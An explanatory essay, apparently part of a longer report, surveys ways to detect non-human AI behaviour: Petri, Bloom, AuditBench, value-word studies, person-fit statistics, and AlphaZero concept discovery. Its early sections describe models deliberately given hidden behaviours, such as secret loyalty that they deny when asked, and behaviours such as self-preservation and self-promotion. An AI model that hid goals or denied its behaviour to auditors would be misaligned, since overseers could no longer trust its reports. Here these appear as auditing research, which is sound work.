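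Petri 3.0 can run tests with a model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software that surrounds the model in use. Anthropic released it in May 2026 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the handover will make the results more credible outside the company. In a report on automated alignment research, it also acknowledges that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

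### Measuring a behaviour once someone has found it

Bloom, another Anthropic tool, starts from a behaviour that a researcher has already named. One model analyses the behaviour, a second writes scenarios that might elicit it, a third runs them on the tested model, and a fourth scores the resulting conversations from 1 to 10 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researchers used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions.

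To check Bloom, researchers used hidden instructions to give models ten different quirks, then compared each altered model with an ordinary copy. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The researchers discovered this about the ordinary model only because the comparison had failed.

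The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was reasonably accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between its scores and human scores on 40 transcripts. The choice of investigator, the model that runs the conversations, matters more. One quirk made the tested model increasingly peppy. With most investigators, the gap between the altered model and the ordinary one was about 6 points, but with GPT-5 it was 1 point. A researcher who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

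Researchers can also measure how often an investigator finds behaviours that they have planted in a model. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which they don't admit to when asked directly. The researchers compared how well an investigator agent did with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. Behaviours planted with invented documents were easier to find than those planted with examples of the behaviour. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder to find.

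Models don't always show the behaviours that researchers try to plant in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) therefore screened 13 models with planted behaviours before using them to test its method, which looks for hidden behaviours by training a limited number of a model's parameters. On prompts meant to trigger its behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an unaltered Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, and the method worked on all seven. Screening makes for a clean test of the method, but an investigator won't know in advance whether a real hidden behaviour is strong enough to meet these criteria.

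A more basic limit of these benchmarks is that someone had to think of each behaviour in order to plant it. Success on *AuditBench*, which has 14 planted behaviours, therefore shows only that an investigator can find the kinds of secrets people already worry about.

### Values in models' own words

Zhang and colleagues measured how far models are from people on the values in a human survey, but this method can't reveal a value that the survey leaves out. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by letting models supply the values. They borrowed personality research's lexical hypothesis, which holds that qualities important to a group become single words in its language.

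The researchers used 15 differently worded prompts to ask more than 30 models, in 525 combinations of model and settings, for words that describe their values. The models gave 43,884 words, which reduced to 197 distinct terms. The researchers used factor analysis to find terms that tended to occur together, grouped them further by meaning, and had a language model name the groups.

| Dimension | Typical words |
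|---|---|
| Competence | accuracy, efficiency, wisdom |
| Character | empathy, kindness, patience |
| Integrity | fairness, transparency, accountability |

Biedma and colleagues call this a structured but non-human value system. But the list uses only words for human values, and it resembles the qualities an employer would want in an assistant, which is roughly what developers train these models to be. Its omissions, such as family, pleasure and religious faith, are more unusual.

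Those values did appear in models that had learned only to predict text, without later training as assistants. One listed family, happiness, money and faith, among other things. These models gave only 11,652 words, but these included 564 distinct terms, which formed four groups resembling those in Schwartz's theory of human values. The models also produced a lot of random text. For example, one completed a sentence beginning with "I" with a question about upgrading computer memory. Some of the variety is therefore probably noise, but the comparison suggests that later training narrowed the set of values.

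Biedma and colleagues also found that the three dimensions don't conflict, whereas in people a concern for achievement can conflict with a concern for others. This may only reflect how the question was asked, since a model listing its values can name both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them. To find out whether the two conflict, a researcher would have to make the model choose between an accurate answer and a kind one.

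The second part of the study did use a less direct test, in which models completed 50 sentences such as "My greatest worry is". GPT-4 scored the completions only for values already on the list, so this test couldn't add a new one. All the models leaned towards competence, and larger ones did so more strongly.

Later work has moved from value words to behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire, for example, starts from things researchers had seen chatbots do, though its scores barely predicted how people rated the models' replies. Dimensions derived from models' self-descriptions may accurately describe only those self-descriptions. Deriving them from behaviour instead would require a large, varied collection of situations, which someone would also have to choose.

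### Answer patterns that no person produces

A statistical check can flag strange behaviour without anyone deciding beforehand what would count as strange. Exam boards look for answer sheets that don't fit the usual pattern, since these can suggest copying or careless answering. Psychometricians call this person fit, and the same calculation works for an AI model.

Suppose that five questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for people, and that two test-takers each get three right:

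| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-taker A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Test-taker B | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

In the version of item response theory where questions differ only in difficulty, both get the same ability estimate, because they have the same number of right answers. But the patterns are not equally likely. For two answer sheets with the same total,

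P(A's pattern) / P(B's pattern) = e^(sum of difficulties B solved − sum of difficulties A solved)

The difficulties of the questions B solved add up to 3 and those of the questions A solved add up to −3, so A's pattern is e^6, or about 400, times as likely as B's. This ratio is the same at every level of ability. On an exam with a hundred questions, a person would be so unlikely to produce a pattern as lopsided as B's that an examiner would suspect something had gone wrong.

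Researchers can also look at which wrong answers a model chooses. If it picks a wrong option every time that almost no students choose, it has probably gone wrong in a way that students don't, even if its total score looks ordinary.

An odd pattern of results doesn't show what caused it. Researchers had to read GPT-5.2's answers to the drone question to find that it had misread the diagram. Memorised solutions could also produce an odd pattern if the training data included the hard questions but not the easy ones.

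The check also needs the answers of individual people, or at least question difficulties estimated from them. It stops working when a model gets everything right, because a very able person could do the same. Its main limit is that it can only find oddities in answers to questions that are on the test.

### Scores that general capability doesn't predict

The same idea works for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index and finds that a model's position on the index predicts most of its benchmark scores well. The difference between the actual and predicted scores, called the residual, shows where a model is unexpectedly good or bad. If one laboratory's models had large residuals on the same few tests, those tests would be a good place to start looking for behaviour that human tests would miss.

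However, residuals can't reveal a weakness that all models share, because a benchmark that every model fails counts as very hard. ARC-AGI-3 revealed such a weakness because people had taken it too.

Researchers could also search for such gaps by following Burnham's proposal to test models on something unusual that hasn't leaked into their training data. Test-makers can't see the training data, but they could improve their chances by inventing the rules of each task, keeping the tasks private and giving them to people as well. They should also publish the tests that models pass, because publishing only the failures would make models look stranger than they are.

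An unusual test may not stay unusual for long. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman on how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means training models on so many kinds of task that few remain unfamiliar. If much of the progress comes from this, a published weakness becomes a target for training, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Researchers looking for non-human weaknesses then have to keep producing new tests, and each result describes only the models available at the time.

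### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

The methods so far all look at what a model does, but researchers can also look for unfamiliar ideas inside the network. Chess is a good test case because programs have long played better than people. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while analysing a position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations",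 but failing to find human concepts there doesn't show that the layers contain non-human ones. A simpler explanation is that the later layers discard information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the non-human ones directly. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the activations, v, that would separate the two:

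minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small tends to leave most entries at zero, so v captures a single idea. If a plan avoids something bad, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers filtered the directions found in this way in two stages. First, they collected positions that illustrated each concept and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if it helped this student in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of those left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

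Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. They tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
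| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move before retreating to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The individual ideas are familiar to strong players, but the grandmasters described how AlphaZero combined them as new or "not natural".

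Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles and the changes add up to a gain of 11, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is decent evidence of improvement but much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

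The grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit of looking for odd moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters already look for odd moves all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions would have shown whether this happened. The researchers did run such a control on the student network, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

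The procedure would be hard to repeat on a chatbot, because most conversations have no equivalent of AlphaZero's search, which supplies thousands of pairs of better and worse plans, or of the rules of chess, which determine who wins. The method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, so it would miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way.

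### Can the search leave human experience?

Automated searches may miss the same behaviour that human tests miss, because they also depend on human ideas. In Automated Capability Discovery, a model that learned from human writing decides what is interestingly new. Even a language for creatures that communicate by echoes is something a science fiction writer would think of. Petri's scenarios come from people, and its judges score transcripts on dimensions that people wrote. If a model did something that fitted none of those dimensions, the transcript could score low on all of them and look fine.

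A searcher can find strange behaviour without imagining it first, by creating a situation and noticing that the result is odd. When GPT-4o gave Llama 3 8B a standard logic puzzle about people in neighbouring houses, Llama repeated the same deductions about a Norwegian and a Swede until it ran out of space. No person would answer like that. GPT-4o's training data could not have included reports of Llama 3 8B's failures, because it ended before that model came out.

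Searches can therefore find behaviour unlike people's more easily than they can find situations that people don't write about. They are useful because people will mostly use these systems in the kinds of situations they write about. They are less reassuring for agents that mostly deal with other agents, because human writing has few examples of this.

Noticing unfamiliar behaviour may be harder than searching for it. An endless loop is easy to spot, but AlphaZero's quiet bishop move looked like a slightly worse version of a normal one. A judge with a human sense of what is reasonable would probably mark such a move as a mistake. Statistical checks and searches inside the network help because they can flag something before anyone understands it.

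The last step still depends on whether people can learn the concepts. The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve could be noise, too hard to learn from four examples, or beyond what any person could learn, and the experiment cannot show which. Schut and colleagues also point out that a description in ordinary language will always resemble ideas that already have names, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

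### Checking answers above the human range

When a system does better than every person in the reference sample, researchers can't use human norms to measure how unusual the result is, and an expert may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks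 (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still had to confirm that the statement proved was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to follow the argument, and the check would have worked even if no mathematician could have found the proof.

Games provide a different kind of check, because one system can play another. Schut and colleagues used two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points. Under the Elo formula,

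expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. No person has to play or judge for this to be meaningful. The rating says which system is better and by how much, though not why.

Researchers can't verify a model's values and habits with a winning game position or a proof, but they can compare the model with other models instead of with people. They did this when they compared altered models with an unaltered Qwen, and quirky models with ordinary copies. They can also test an unfamiliar trait by what it predicts. If a new dimension is supposed to separate two models, it should predict how each will behave in situations that weren't used to find it, whether or not the dimension has a human name. A successful prediction would show that the difference is real, but people would still have to decide whether it is harmful.
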